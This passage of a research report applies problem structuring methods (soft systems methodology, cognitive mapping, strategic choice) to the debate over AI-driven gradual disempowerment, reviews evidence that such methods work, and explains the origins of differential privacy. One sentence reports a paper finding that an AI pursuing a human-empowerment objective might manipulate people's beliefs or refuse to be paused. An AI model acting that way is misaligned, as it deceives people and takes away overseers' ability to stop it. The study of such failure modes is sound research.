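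Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out politics. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form coalitions and fight over it, perhaps well before the technology is powerful enough to displace them. The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, though they discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, and that states with AI police could suppress protest.

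The central term, gradual disempowerment, also remains vague. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines it, even if researchers consider only military systems.

The rest of this section tries both methods on this dispute. The definitions, activities and map are this report's own illustration, based on published papers without interviews. The researchers might well word their views differently.

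### Soft systems methodology, step by step

The analyst starts by drawing a **rich picture**, a sketch of the people involved, their relationships and their complaints. A drawing works well because it can show many relationships at once. In one study of a health authority and a hospital, the Lancaster researchers drew such a tangled picture from their interviews that it became known as "the briar patch". They then showed it to the people they had interviewed and asked what was wrong with it.

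At this stage, the analyst also asks who has power and who might own the problem. Checkland advises including possible owners who haven't noticed that they have a problem. A rich picture of gradual disempowerment would show wages passing from firms to workers, taxes and votes from citizens to the state, and AI companies lobbying lawmakers. It might also show a tax office, since much of its revenue depends on people having wages, though few people would think of tax officials as having a stake in AI alignment.

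The next step is to write **root definitions**. Each one describes a purposeful activity from a stated point of view, in the form "do P by Q in order to achieve R". The writer has to say what the activity is, how to carry it out and why anyone would want it, and needs a plausible reason to think that Q is a way of doing P. Here are two rival definitions for gradual disempowerment:

- *Dependence:* keep institutions responsive to people, by limiting how much work and decision making they delegate to AI, in order to prevent a permanent loss of human influence.
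- *Challenge:* keep each delegation to AI open to challenge, by giving the people it affects the information and legal power to reverse it, in order to let the public decide how far AI spreads.

The dependence definition follows Kulveit and colleagues' argument, although they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The challenge definition takes its view of society from Jedlička, who does not propose such a scheme.

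The writer then checks each definition against six headings, whose initials spell **CATWOE**. Customers are the people the activity benefits or harms, and actors are the people who carry it out. The transformation is the change the activity makes. The worldview is the belief that makes this change seem worthwhile. The owner is whoever could stop the activity, and the environment is what everyone has to take as given.

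| | Dependence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Everyone whom the institutions serve, including later generations | People affected by a delegated decision |
| Actors | Regulators, statisticians, researchers | Unions, courts, professional bodies, campaigners |
| Transformation | Institutions that are ceasing to need people become institutions that still need them | Delegations that nobody can undo become delegations that people can undo |
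| Worldview | Institutions serve people mainly because they need them | People resist changes they dislike if they have the means |
| Owner | Governments, which could lift the limits | Legislatures, which could withdraw the powers |
| Environment | Competition between firms and between states | The same competition, and conflict between groups that see AI differently |

In a transformation, the output must be the input in a changed state. A common mistake is to write that the input becomes a different thing, as in Checkland's example of turning the "need for food" into "food".

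The two definitions conflict most over worldview. If the dependence view is right, legal rights to challenge AI will become ineffective once nobody needs the people who hold them, whereas the challenge view implies that general limits on delegation will stop people from using AI even where they are happy with it.

The exercise also exposes weaknesses in both schemes. The owners of the dependence scheme are governments, which are among the institutions it is supposed to restrain. It is also doubtful that its Q would achieve its P, because slave economies depended completely on the labour of people who had almost no say. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need. The challenge scheme relies on people finding out that something has gone wrong, which may be difficult if their information also comes from AI systems.

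For each definition, the analyst builds an **activity model**, a set of about seven linked activities that anyone carrying out the definition would logically have to perform. It should take about 20 minutes. Checkland stresses that the result does not describe any real organisation and only supplies questions to ask about the real situation. A model for the dependence definition could contain these activities:

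1. Choose which institutions to watch.
2. Decide what counts as human influence in each.
3. Measure that influence, and how much the institution delegates to AI.
4. Find the level of delegation at which the institution stops responding to people.
5. Set limits below that level.
6. Enforce the limits.
7. Monitor whether they work and at what cost, and adjust them.

The model for the challenge definition would include keeping a record of delegated decisions, telling the people affected, hearing their challenges, and retaining staff who can take the work back. Retaining staff is easy to overlook, but a court order to stop using an AI system achieves little if nobody at the agency remembers how to do the job.

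In the **comparison**, the participants go through the activities and ask whether anyone does them now, how, and how well. For the third activity in the dependence model, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. The fourth activity has no such measures, and they list the search for tipping points among their open questions. Without known tipping points, a regulator could learn that AI makes 40% of a company's major decisions and still not know whether that was too much.

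Finally, the participants look for **changes that are both desirable and feasible**. A change must make sense in light of the models, and the participants must be able to carry it out given their history and culture. They do not have to settle whose worldview is correct. Checkland asks only for an accommodation, a course of action that people with different views can live with.

Strict limits on delegation would probably not be feasible at present, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others. A smaller change that would suit both sides is for public agencies to keep a register of decisions they have delegated to AI and hold regular exercises in which staff do the work without it. This would give people who hold the dependence view measurements, and those who hold the challenge view information to act on.

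### Cognitive mapping

Soft systems methodology starts from possible purposes, whereas cognitive mapping, which Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann developed with colleagues, starts from what individuals say about a problem. Cognitive mapping is the main tool of a larger procedure called Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA). It draws on the psychologist George Kelly's theory that people understand a thing partly by what they contrast it with. For example, "keep people in charge" means something different to someone thinking "rather than AI" than to someone thinking "rather than shareholders".

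In *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping*, Ackermann, Eden and Cropper have the mapper break a person's account into phrases of no more than about 12 words, keeping the speaker's language where possible. If a phrase's meaning is unclear, the mapper asks for its contrast and writes it after three dots, which stand for "rather than". Arrows run from means to ends, and a minus sign marks an arrow that leads to a phrase's contrast instead of the phrase itself. Goals go at the top of the page, with broad directions below them and detailed options at the bottom.

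Their example is a manager who has to choose between centralising a service at Leeds and opening local offices. The manager expects local offices to improve the service but also to increase administrative costs, so arrows run from this choice towards both outcomes. The manager also mentions that current management initiatives favour delegating authority, without explaining what this has to do with offices. An interviewer could ask, but a mapper who has only the transcript must guess. Ackermann and colleagues guess that the initiatives are a reason to open local offices. They warn that no map of an account is definitive, since different mappers will interpret the same words differently.

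With a group, the facilitator interviews each member alone, then merges their maps wherever two people have used the same concept. The members see the merged map without names, which helps them judge an idea without regard to who proposed it.

The map below merges three sources in this way. Most of its concepts come from Kulveit and colleagues, the role of opposition from Jedlička, and the role of skill from *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which describes how institutions that bypass human judgement lose the capacity to exercise it. The last two columns replace the map's arrows, and arrows with a minus sign appear under "makes less likely".

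| Name | Concept | Makes more likely | Makes less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | rivals gain by delegating quickly … can afford to be cautious | delegation | |
| Delegation | institutions hand decisions to AI … leave them to people | company power, opposition | need for people, skill |
| Need for people | institutions rely on people's work … run without it | influence | |
| Skill | people can do and check the work … have forgotten how | opposition | delegation |
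| Company power | AI companies sway lawmakers … have little sway | | reversibility |
| Opposition | people organise against delegation … put up with it | reversibility | |
| Reversibility | people can undo a delegation … are stuck with it | influence | delegation |
| Influence | people shape what institutions do … lose this for good | | |

Analysts first look for **central concepts**. Seven of the 12 arrows start or end at delegation, as expected in a dispute about delegation. Reversibility comes next with four. This suggests studying what makes a delegation hard to undo as well as how much institutions delegate.

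The map contains four **loops**, and all of them pass through delegation. Three reinforce it:

- Delegation wears away skill, and institutions without skilled people have to delegate more.
- Delegation makes AI companies powerful, and they use their power to make it harder to undo.
- People who have lost the skill to do the work are less able to organise against delegation, so less of it is reversed.

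The remaining loop works against delegation, because people organise in response and win the power to undo it. The count of three to one does not predict the outcome, since one strong loop can outweigh several weak ones. But the map does narrow the disagreement. Delegation provokes opposition, but it also wears away the skills people would need to resist. Jedlička stresses the provocation, and *Policy myopia* stresses the loss of skill. Both effects can be real, so the two sides could investigate which is larger and how soon each takes hold.

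**Gaps** in the map are as useful as loops. No arrow leads to competition, so the map shows no way to reduce the pressure that starts the process. Kulveit and colleagues say that international coordination would be needed, and a fuller map would have to show what could bring it about. The map also has only a single arrow from how much people are needed to how much influence they have. In an interview, the mapper would ask how being needed gives people influence, whether through taxes, strikes, or officials who refuse orders. The objection about slave economies concerns this same link.

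The two methods can also be combined, because a transformation in soft systems methodology has the same two-ended form as a concept on a cognitive map (Georgiou, 2012, *Messing about in transformations*). Someone with many proposed transformations can map them to see which ones lead to others and where to start. Here, making delegations reversible might be worth attempting first, because it would leave more time to find out whether general limits were necessary.

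### What becomes researchable, and what stays in dispute

The arrow from delegation to skill leads to the most manageable study. A benefits office could randomly assign some of its caseworkers to work with an AI system for six months while the others worked without one. Both groups would then spend a week deciding cases without AI, and researchers would count how many planted errors each group caught. This study does well on most of the five questions in the first section, because its terms are clear, other offices could repeat the count, both groups would work under the same rules, and the cost would be modest. Its weakness is the link to the original worry, because people fear a permanent loss, and caseworkers who get worse at one task can be retrained.

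To test the arrow from delegation to opposition, researchers could compare agencies that adopted AI at different times and see whether appeals rose or fell afterwards, and how many succeeded. They would need to check a sample of the decisions independently to tell whether any fall in appeals came from better decisions or from people giving up.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers a narrower concept, situational disempowerment, and studies it in how people use language models. Deferring to an AI system does not by itself count, since people often sensibly defer to experts. The paper connects this concept to the larger worry through competition. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' work expresses different values, the economy will gradually come to reflect those values. An experimenter could give the same assignments to people working with and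 without AI assistants and compare the results.

Researchers can also start from a formal definition. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) replaces the usual goals of an AI system with a mathematical measure of human power, which the system tries to increase across people and over time. The analysis found that this gives the system useful incentives, such as asking people for confirmation, but might also lead it to manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused. The paper did not examine people's power to affect what others can achieve, which makes up most of politics, so it leaves out the part of the worry that concerns institutions.

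These studies will not settle every disagreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but points out that assessing it requires value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. If voters freely choose to let an AI system set their taxes, people may disagree about whether the voters have lost influence or exercised it. The paper also treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, which no experiment today can establish about the future.

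The conflict between the two worldviews will also be hard to settle with present evidence. If people successfully resist AI in the next few years, a supporter of the dependence view can reply that institutions still needed them at the time. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling picture of how highly capable AI could be part of society while people keep meaningful influence. Without one, people can measure a decline in influence and still disagree about how much decline to accept.

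### What a research field lacks

Both methods were designed for consultants and assume that a client has called one in. The client was the project's director in the Concorde case and the new marketing director in an early Lancaster study of a failing textile company. Such a client can get the parties into one room, decide when they have discussed the problem long enough, and pay for what follows. The methods also need a facilitator to run the discussion without taking a side. Mingers (2008) explains in *Reaching the Problems that Traditional OR/MS Methods Cannot Reach* that the participants should do much of the work themselves, because they know the situation and have to commit to acting on the result.

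Alignment research could easily find facilitators, perhaps among the people who already run its workshops, but it has no client. Funders come closest, but they can only choose what to pay for, and researchers who dislike the choice can look for money elsewhere. Governments and companies, not researchers, would have to carry out most of the changes that a discussion of gradual disempowerment would suggest, and some of those companies profit from the delegation in question. Nearly everyone stands to lose influence, so a workshop couldn't include all the people affected.

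The closest precedent for mapping rival views in a research field may be a project for the prison department of the UK Home Office. Eden and Ackermann (2004), in *Cognitive mapping expert views for policy analysis in the public sector*, used maps to collect and compare many experts' views on a major policy issue. The project had to reconcile those views, as a research field would, but it had a department that could use the result.

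Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by choosing a smaller problem. They cannot decide how much a society should delegate to AI, but a funder and a few research groups who disagree about gradual disempowerment can decide which study to run next. That decision has a client and participants who can act. The participants also have a reason to accept an accommodation, because both sides would learn from an experiment whose outcome they predict differently. The strategic choice approach, a related method, deals more directly with choosing what to do now and what to defer until more is known.

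## The strategic choice approach, and whether structuring methods work

The strategic choice approach is a method for groups that must make decisions before they know as much as they would like. John Friend developed it with Allen Hickling during the 1960s and 1970s, at first mainly with British local authorities and town planners. It came out of practical projects rather than a theory, as Hobbs (2023) points out in *The Strategic Choice Approach in shaping public policies*. A typical workshop brings together 6 to 15 people for half a day to two days, with a facilitator and flip charts around the walls.

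### Four modes

Participants first list whatever concerns them about the situation, then sort the list. Friend (2002) distinguishes three types of entry in *The Strategic Adviser*, the manual for a program that leads users through the approach. Choices the participants can make become decision areas, matters they have little or no influence over become uncertainty areas, and their values and goals become comparison areas, which later serve as criteria.

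The group then works in four modes. In **shaping**, it asks how its decision areas are connected and picks a few to concentrate on, because they are important, urgent or linked to many others. In **designing**, it lists the options in each area and works out which can be combined. In **comparing**, it judges the combinations against its criteria. In **choosing**, it decides what to commit to now and how to handle the remaining uncertainties. The group can switch modes whenever that seems useful. For instance, if it finds that every combination is too expensive, it goes back to designing and looks for cheaper options.

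Suppose a funder and several research groups disagree about gradual disempowerment and have to choose one study of human influence to run next. They have settled on four decision areas. (The options, exclusions and counts in this example are illustrative.)

| Decision area | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of influence | legal powers; people's share of income; ability to reverse a decision |
| Scale | one organisation; a national economy |
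| Evidence | historical records; simulated organisations |
| Result | a warning threshold; a causal estimate |

A warning threshold is a level of delegation to AI at which someone should step in. A causal estimate measures how much a given amount of delegation changes people's influence. Taking one option from each row gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible designs.

Instead of debating 24 designs, the group checks the options two at a time and rules out pairs that don't go together. There are 30 pairs here, which saves nothing, but the advantage grows quickly with the size of the problem. Ten areas with three options each would give 59,049 designs and only 405 pairs. In this example, the group rules out four pairs:

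- *Reversal with records.* Records show which decisions an organisation reversed, but seldom which ones it could have reversed.
- *Legal powers with simulation.* People in a simulated organisation have whatever powers the experimenter gave them.
- *Share of income with one organisation.* A firm may cut its wage bill while its former workers earn as much elsewhere.
- *Threshold with simulation.* Nobody should set an alarm for real institutions at a level found only in artificial ones.

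Designs that measure legal powers now have to use records, but they can have either scale and either result, so four remain. Designs that measure income have to cover a national economy. They can produce either result if they use records, but only a causal estimate if they use simulation, so three remain. Designs that measure reversal have to use simulation and can therefore produce only a causal estimate, but they can have either scale, so two remain. In total, nine designs remain.

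None of the nine gives a warning threshold for people's ability to reverse decisions. The group never ruled out that combination directly, but two separate exclusions together eliminate it. Some members may have wanted such a threshold most, since a regulator would like to be warned before delegation becomes irreversible.

The group can also work out which exclusion, if dropped, would add the most designs. Dropping the ban on studying reversal with records would raise the number from nine to 13. Dropping either the income or the threshold exclusion would raise it to 12, and dropping the one on legal powers would raise it to 11. The records exclusion is also the easiest to check, because some agencies may have kept notes on attempts to take work back from a computer system. Friend's program makes such comparisons easy by letting users attach a reason to each exclusion and suspend it later.

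Checking options in pairs can miss conflicts that involve three or more. Any two of three options may fit within the budget even though all three together exceed it, so someone has to read through the remaining designs for such conflicts.

The group then compares the remaining candidates in pairs. One candidate might use records of a national economy to find a threshold for people's share of income. Another might use a simulated organisation to estimate how delegation affects the ability to reverse decisions. For each criterion, the participants judge which candidate has the advantage, on a scale from negligible to extreme, and mark how unsure they are. They might give the records study a clear advantage on cost and the simulation an advantage on relevance, but be so unsure about relevance that either could be ahead on it. Mingers sees it as a strength of the approach that nobody has to express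 these judgements in money or even numbers.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Friend observed that people stuck on a difficult decision tend to call for three remedies: more research, clearer guidance on policy, or a wider discussion that includes related decisions. He concluded that they were reacting to different kinds of uncertainty, each needing its own response.

Uncertainty about the **environment** concerns facts outside the group's control and calls for a technical response, such as a survey, a forecast or a model. In the example, nobody knows how closely staff in a simulated organisation behave like staff in a real one. Uncertainty about **values** calls for a political response, such as consulting policy makers or the people affected, or reconciling their interests. The group might not know whether a fall in people's share of income matters if their legal powers stay intact. Uncertainty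 about **related decisions** calls for what Friend terms a connective response, meaning negotiation or joint planning with whoever is making those decisions. A national statistics office may be about to change what it asks firms about their use of AI, and the group would learn more about this by asking the office than by modelling.

Researchers are likely to favour the technical response, since research is what they know how to do. But a better simulation won't settle whose influence should count. Friend thinks sorting uncertainties this way more often reduces than increases the effort people spend gathering information.

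A session usually ends with what Friend calls a progress package and Mingers a commitment package. It is a grid of four cells, and for the example it could look like this:

| | Decisions | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | Fund a six-month pilot with one simulated organisation, measuring how well staff can reverse AI decisions | Ask ten public agencies for records of work they took back from software; ask each side what result would change its mind |
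| **Later** | Choose a measure for a national study once the statistics office has settled its questions | Whether simulated organisations predict real ones: do nothing yet, but review this after the pilot |

The bottom row is the unusual part, because most plans leave out the questions that planners have chosen to postpone. Without that list, other people can't tell whether the planners postponed a question or overlooked it.

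Judged by the five questions in the first section, the approach is most useful for stating the permitted moves and assumptions, because every exclusion is an assumption that others can challenge. It doesn't define "influence" or provide a test of success. It also relies on the group to list the options, so a group that never thinks of a good measure will still be choosing among poor ones, however well it organises the choice.

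### What users report

In surveys, practitioners rate problem structuring methods in general favourably. Mingers describes a survey of operations researchers and systems practitioners in which over 90 respondents had used soft systems methodology, and 63% of them rated their success with it as "good" or "very good". In another, 64 practitioners described 167 projects that each combined at least two methods, either soft or mathematical, and gave them a median success rating of 6 out of 7. Mingers argues that this evidence, along with counts of papers and citations, shows "conclusively" that soft methods work in practice.

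The surveys and citation counts are weak evidence that structuring methods work. The practitioners were rating their own work. Fewer than half of those approached for the first survey replied, and people who had done well with the method may have been more likely to reply. Citations show that academics find the methods worth writing about, but they don't measure whether a hospital or a river is better off.

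Researchers have looked harder at a related method called group model building. A facilitator helps a group to build a model of the feedback loops behind its problem, sometimes as a diagram and sometimes as a full computer simulation. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, in *Group Model Building*, an early report on a longer review, collected 81 cases and recorded what each one said about its results:

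| Outcome | Cases reporting it | Cases reporting its absence | Cases that didn't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight into the problem | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| Commitment to the results | 27 | 3 | 51 |
| Better communication | 31 | 1 | 49 |
| Positive reaction | 21 | 0 | 60 |

In 33 of the 64 projects that dealt with a real problem, the organisation went on to change something. In 19 cases, things reportedly improved as a result.

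The table shows suspiciously few failures, and Rouwette and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of negative reports points to a bias towards positive studies. A consultant has little reason to publish a workshop that went badly, and a client may forbid it. The measurements were also weak. Of the 81 cases, 67 were qualitative case studies. Of the 14 with numbers, 12 relied on questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards, so only two measured insight and agreement objectively.

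In those two studies, which are the most informative, participants understood the problem significantly better afterwards. In one, their views of the problem did not become significantly more alike. In the other, a field experiment, they came to agree more about goals but not significantly more about strategies for change. A group that has to choose its next study needs to agree about strategy.

Rouwette and colleagues give several reasons to distrust what participants say after a workshop. Clients and consultants save face by playing down what went wrong. Participants may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, and in a group interview one person can dominate. They may also have learned about the problem from events outside the workshop. Memory is unreliable too. Dunbar's biologists forgot within days how they had reached their conclusions. Most of these studies also had no comparison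 group, so we can't tell from them what the same people would have achieved in two days with a competent chair and no method.

Some of the methods also have a standard for success that is easy to meet. Van Mullekom and Vennix (2000), in *Structuring managerial problem situations*, compared group model building with soft systems methodology and with SODA, the procedure built around cognitive mapping. They argue that in the latter two, a decision counts as good if the participants agree with it, even if it has little practical effect. That may be reasonable for a management team stalled by a quarrel, but researchers can agree on a question and still have no way to tell whether they have answered it.

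They can also agree on the wrong question. Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, calls this a Type III error, by analogy with Type I and Type II errors in statistics. He retells a fable by the management theorist Russell Ackoff about an office building with slow lifts. Engineers offer the manager more lifts, faster lifts or a computer to control them, all of which cost too much. A young assistant suggests mirrors in the lobbies, and people stop complaining because they are no longer bored. Dunn treats the mirrors as the answer to the correct problem, which they are if the manager is worried that tenants will leave. But they only hide the problem for a tenant who keeps missing the start of meetings. The mirrors would have scored well in a satisfaction survey either way.

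### Experiments and a failure

The few controlled comparisons are less encouraging than the case reports. In *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, 13 groups made a decision using group model building and 13 made one without it. The preliminary results showed "no winners" in either the quality of the decisions or the members' ratings of the process, though some differences in the ratings seemed worth testing further.

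McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, gave each member of a group private information about one department of the *Saturday Evening Post* magazine. The members had to pool what they knew to find policies that would improve the magazine's performance. Some participants received only the minutes of a meeting. Others built a diagram of the causes and feedback loops themselves, and others received a finished diagram, which in one version of the experiment came with all the private information. Using a diagram made no difference to how much weight people gave to the critical information, how well they understood the situation, or how confident they were in their decisions. Among those who built their own diagram, these three measures were correlated, so people who understood more were also more confident. That pattern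 is desirable, but it doesn't show that building the diagram improved anyone's understanding.

These experiments tested whether a model helps people with a task someone else had set. They don't show whether a model helps people who can't agree on what the task is, as problem structuring methods are meant to.

Lami and Tavella (2019), in *On the usefulness of soft OR models in decision making*, came closer to that question by comparing three workshops of master's students. One used the strategic choice approach, one used soft systems methodology, and in the third the students organised themselves without either method. The workshops differed in their outcomes and in how useful the approach was. But there was only one workshop for each approach, so the differences could have come from the students as easily as from the methods.

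The evidence has improved since the first reviews. In *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), Rouwette and colleagues extended their review to 107 cases, and complained that the reporting and assessment of results varied widely between them. By 2016, when Scott, Cavana and Cameron published *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, there were at least 45 quantitative studies. Scott and colleagues found some evidence that group model building improves communication and consensus more than ordinary facilitation does. They also noted that nobody had compared it with other problem structuring methods, and asked for more objective measures to supplement the surveys.

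Henk Akkermans compared six projects in his doctoral research, and the fourth was reported as a failure. Its issue was politically sensitive and too broad for the group to find a focus. Rouwette and colleagues report that the participants gained no insight, felt no commitment, communicated no better, reached no consensus and changed nothing. They partly blame the unstructured discussion, which was a poor choice for such a sensitive issue. Akkermans and Vennix (1997) assessed six projects and also found that some textbook claims about what makes group model building work did not hold up.

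Gradual disempowerment is broad and politically sensitive, so the failed case may be a better guide to how a workshop on it would go than the average of the other 80. This is another reason to narrow the subject before the meeting.

Together, the studies make it likely that these methods help people understand one another, and fairly likely that people learn something about their problem. They provide almost no evidence on whether a group ends up with a better-posed problem, because the reviewers did not count that outcome. A research group that tries one of the methods could collect such evidence with little effort. It could write down its question before and after the workshop, mix both versions with those from groups that only held a discussion, and ask outsiders to score them all on the five questions without knowing which was which.

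### The American dispute

In the United States, the argument has been about whether the methods belong to operations research. Mingers made the case for them in *Taming Hard Problems with Soft O.R.* (2009), an article in the magazine of INFORMS, the country's professional society for the field. He blamed a circle in which the leading journals publish only mathematical work, academics need those journals for promotion, and students therefore never learn anything else. The same year, 49 academics from around the world signed a letter complaining that the journal *Operations Research* excluded soft methods. Its editor, David Simchi-Levi, replied that papers not based on "rigorous mathematical models" should go elsewhere.

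The critics' more substantial objection is that soft methods merely mask "the preconceived notions and prejudices of the investigator", as an anonymous referee put it to Mingers in 1998. The referee also asked to see some successes. Mingers answered that mathematical modelling can't avoid such judgements either. Before anyone writes an equation, somebody has to decide what to include, over what period and for whose benefit. He added that defining the discipline by its mathematics confuses its means with its ends, like defining medicine as the prescription of drugs.

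Mingers's answer is a good defence of problem structuring in general, but the referee also wanted to know whether these particular methods do it well. Another defence, *Problem structuring methods 'in the Dock'* (2012), partly concedes this doubt by naming two obstacles. The first is that the modelling produces insights rather than testable results. The second is that the methods demand a lot of their users, who have to manage both the content of the discussion and the way the group works. Mingers himself called for a research programme that would compare projects using soft methods, mathematical ones, both or neither.

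In *Dealing with complexity*, Kogetsidis (2025) reviewed 15 years of published applications. He found that the main structuring methods were as popular as before and often combined with mathematical techniques, but still less accepted in the United States than in Europe.

### Research organisations as clients

A few research organisations have applied these methods to their own work. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI surveyed six of the methods in *Problem structuring methods*, then used soft systems methodology to examine what its own operations researchers had to do to fulfil their vision. This is close to what an alignment team would need, since the researchers both had the problem and would have to act on it.

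*Decision conferencing for science prioritisation in the UK public sector* (Morton, Bird and colleagues, 2011) describes how two British public bodies, the unit that ran the national measurement programmes and the Environment Agency's science department, chose between science projects. In decision conferencing, the main people involved meet for an intensive workshop, usually over several days, while an analyst builds a numerical model of the options in front of them. The model is meant to help them see what their preferences imply, and they can reject its ranking.

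Both British bodies controlled their own list of projects, and these methods work most naturally for groups with that kind of control. Franco observes in *Problem Structuring Methods as Intervention Tools* that groups mostly use them within a single framework of authority, where most members have the power to act on what they recommend. A safety team inside one company has such a framework, as does a foundation with a budget to spend, and either could work through a set of options like the 24 designs above in an afternoon.

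## Data privacy: a vague worry that received a definition

Workshop methods can help a group agree on a question, but they don't supply a test for the answer. Government statisticians lacked such a test for decades. They agreed that published statistics should not harm anyone's privacy, and US law forbids any census publication from which a reader could identify a person's answers. But nobody had said precisely what counts as harm. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reviewed the US laws and found none precise enough to determine which tables an agency could release. Computer scientists published a usable definition in 2006.

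### Dalenius's demand

Leaving out names does not solve the problem. In one of the committee's examples, a table shows that 36 people in a state receive an average monthly benefit of $190. If $190 is also the most that anyone can receive, all 36 must receive exactly $190.

The committee adopted a definition that the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed in 1977. Under this definition, statistics disclose something about a person if someone can use them to determine a fact about that person more accurately than would otherwise be possible. The definition is very broad, covering facts that the survey did not collect and people it did not include.

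Taken as a requirement, Dalenius's definition means that no one should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. Dalenius did not ask for that much. He and Thomas Jabine warned in their chapter that requiring zero risk would end a large proportion of releases. *Data Swapping* (Fienberg and McIntyre, 2005) describes his view as probabilistic: every release carries some risk, and data managers have to weigh it. Statisticians therefore had a definition of disclosure but no agreed way to decide how much disclosure was too much.

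### Why useful data cannot meet the demand

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Cynthia Dwork took the strict version seriously because cryptographers had already achieved something like it. An eavesdropper who intercepts a well-encrypted message learns nothing about its contents. Dwork proved that no useful database can offer the same protection.

In her example, the exact height of the radio presenter Terry Gross is private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose someone knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells them little until they see the database, and then they can work out her height. They have learned something private about Gross from the database, even if it holds no record of her.

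The general proof, which Dwork developed with Moni Naor, constructs a similar hint for any useful database. Suppose the secret is whether Ann has a certain illness, and the database will reveal whether most people in her town smoke. Suppose also that yes and no are equally likely answers to the smoking question. A friend who knows both answers says only whether they are the same or different. Until the statistics come out, this hint does not change the odds that Ann is ill. Afterwards, anyone who heard it can work out whether she is. Longer secrets need more published answers, but the hint requires only that the statistics tell readers something they could not have predicted, as useful statistics must. Adding noise does not prevent the disclosure if the answers remain mostly right.

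Encryption avoids the problem because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A statistical agency can't separate its readers this way, since anyone who uses the tables may also be the snoop. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) attribute the difficulty to "usefulness itself". They concede that their snoop is "arguably contrived" and warn against giving up on limiting disclosure.

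### Comparing the data with and without one person

Gross could not have protected her height by staying out of the database. Dwork therefore replaced the absolute demand with a relative one: any outcome should be almost equally likely whether or not a person takes part.

A randomised function K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

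Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

- **K** is the procedure that turns the data into something to publish. It is randomised, so the same data can produce different outputs.
- **D₁ and D₂** are the data with and without one person's record. Either can be the larger one, so the limit applies in both directions.
- **S** is any group of outputs that someone might care about, such as all the tables that would lead an insurer to refuse Gross cover. The symbol ∈ means "is in".
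- **Pr** is the probability that comes from K's own random choices. What a snoop already knows does not enter into it, so no hint can break the guarantee.
- **ε** (epsilon) sets how far the probability may move, and e is the constant 2.718... At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data at all. At ε = 0.1 one record can raise a probability by about 11%, and at ε = 1 it can multiply it by about 2.7.

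### A worked example

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, satisfies this definition. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails.

| True answer | Probability of reporting yes | Probability of reporting no |
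|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| No | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In each column, the larger probability is three times the smaller, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Here D₁ and D₂ differ in one person's true answer, rather than in whether she took part. Researchers use both versions of the definition. If a snoop thought there was a 20% chance that someone had evaded tax, a reported yes would raise that estimate to only 43%.

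The survey can still estimate the share of the group that has evaded tax. If that share is p, the expected share of yes reports is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, which equals 1/4 + p/2. If 3,500 of 10,000 people report yes, the estimate is p = 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.2, or 2,000 people. The coin tosses give this estimate a standard error of about 87 people.

An agency that people trust with their true answers can publish a much more accurate total by adding noise only once, to the total itself. Dwork scales the noise to the sensitivity of the statistic, which is the most that one person can change it. For a count, the sensitivity is 1. If the agency draws the noise x from a distribution whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|/σ), the count has ε = 1/σ. For ε = ln 3, σ is about 0.91, and the standard error falls from 87 people to 1.3.

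The noise added to each cell in a table of counts need not grow with the number of cells, because a new person adds 1 to only one of them. Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith noticed this first, and Dwork wrote that their example was pivotal in convincing her that the approach was viable.

### Why results could accumulate

If an agency publishes one result with privacy level ε₁ and another from the same data with ε₂, the two together have a level of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This composition property holds because the probability of seeing both results is a product of two probabilities. One person's record can change the first by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). Dwork proved that noise of this kind keeps its guarantee even when someone chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

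Two randomised questions about the same person therefore raise the ratio from 3 to 9. If a survey asked the tax question ten times with fresh coins, the ratio could reach 59,049 and the protection would be gone. An agency can prevent this by setting a total ε budget in advance and counting each question against it.

Older methods have no such rule, as an example in Dwork (2026), *An American privacy emergency*, illustrates. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency publishes employment totals only for groups of businesses, so that no figure describes a single firm, and each total looks safe when checked separately. Suppose the two breweries together employ 32 people, the two South Bend firms employ 29, and the county's two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 21. Adding the first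 and last totals gives 53, which counts the North Bend brewery's employees twice and those of each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the 29 South Bend employees leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees.

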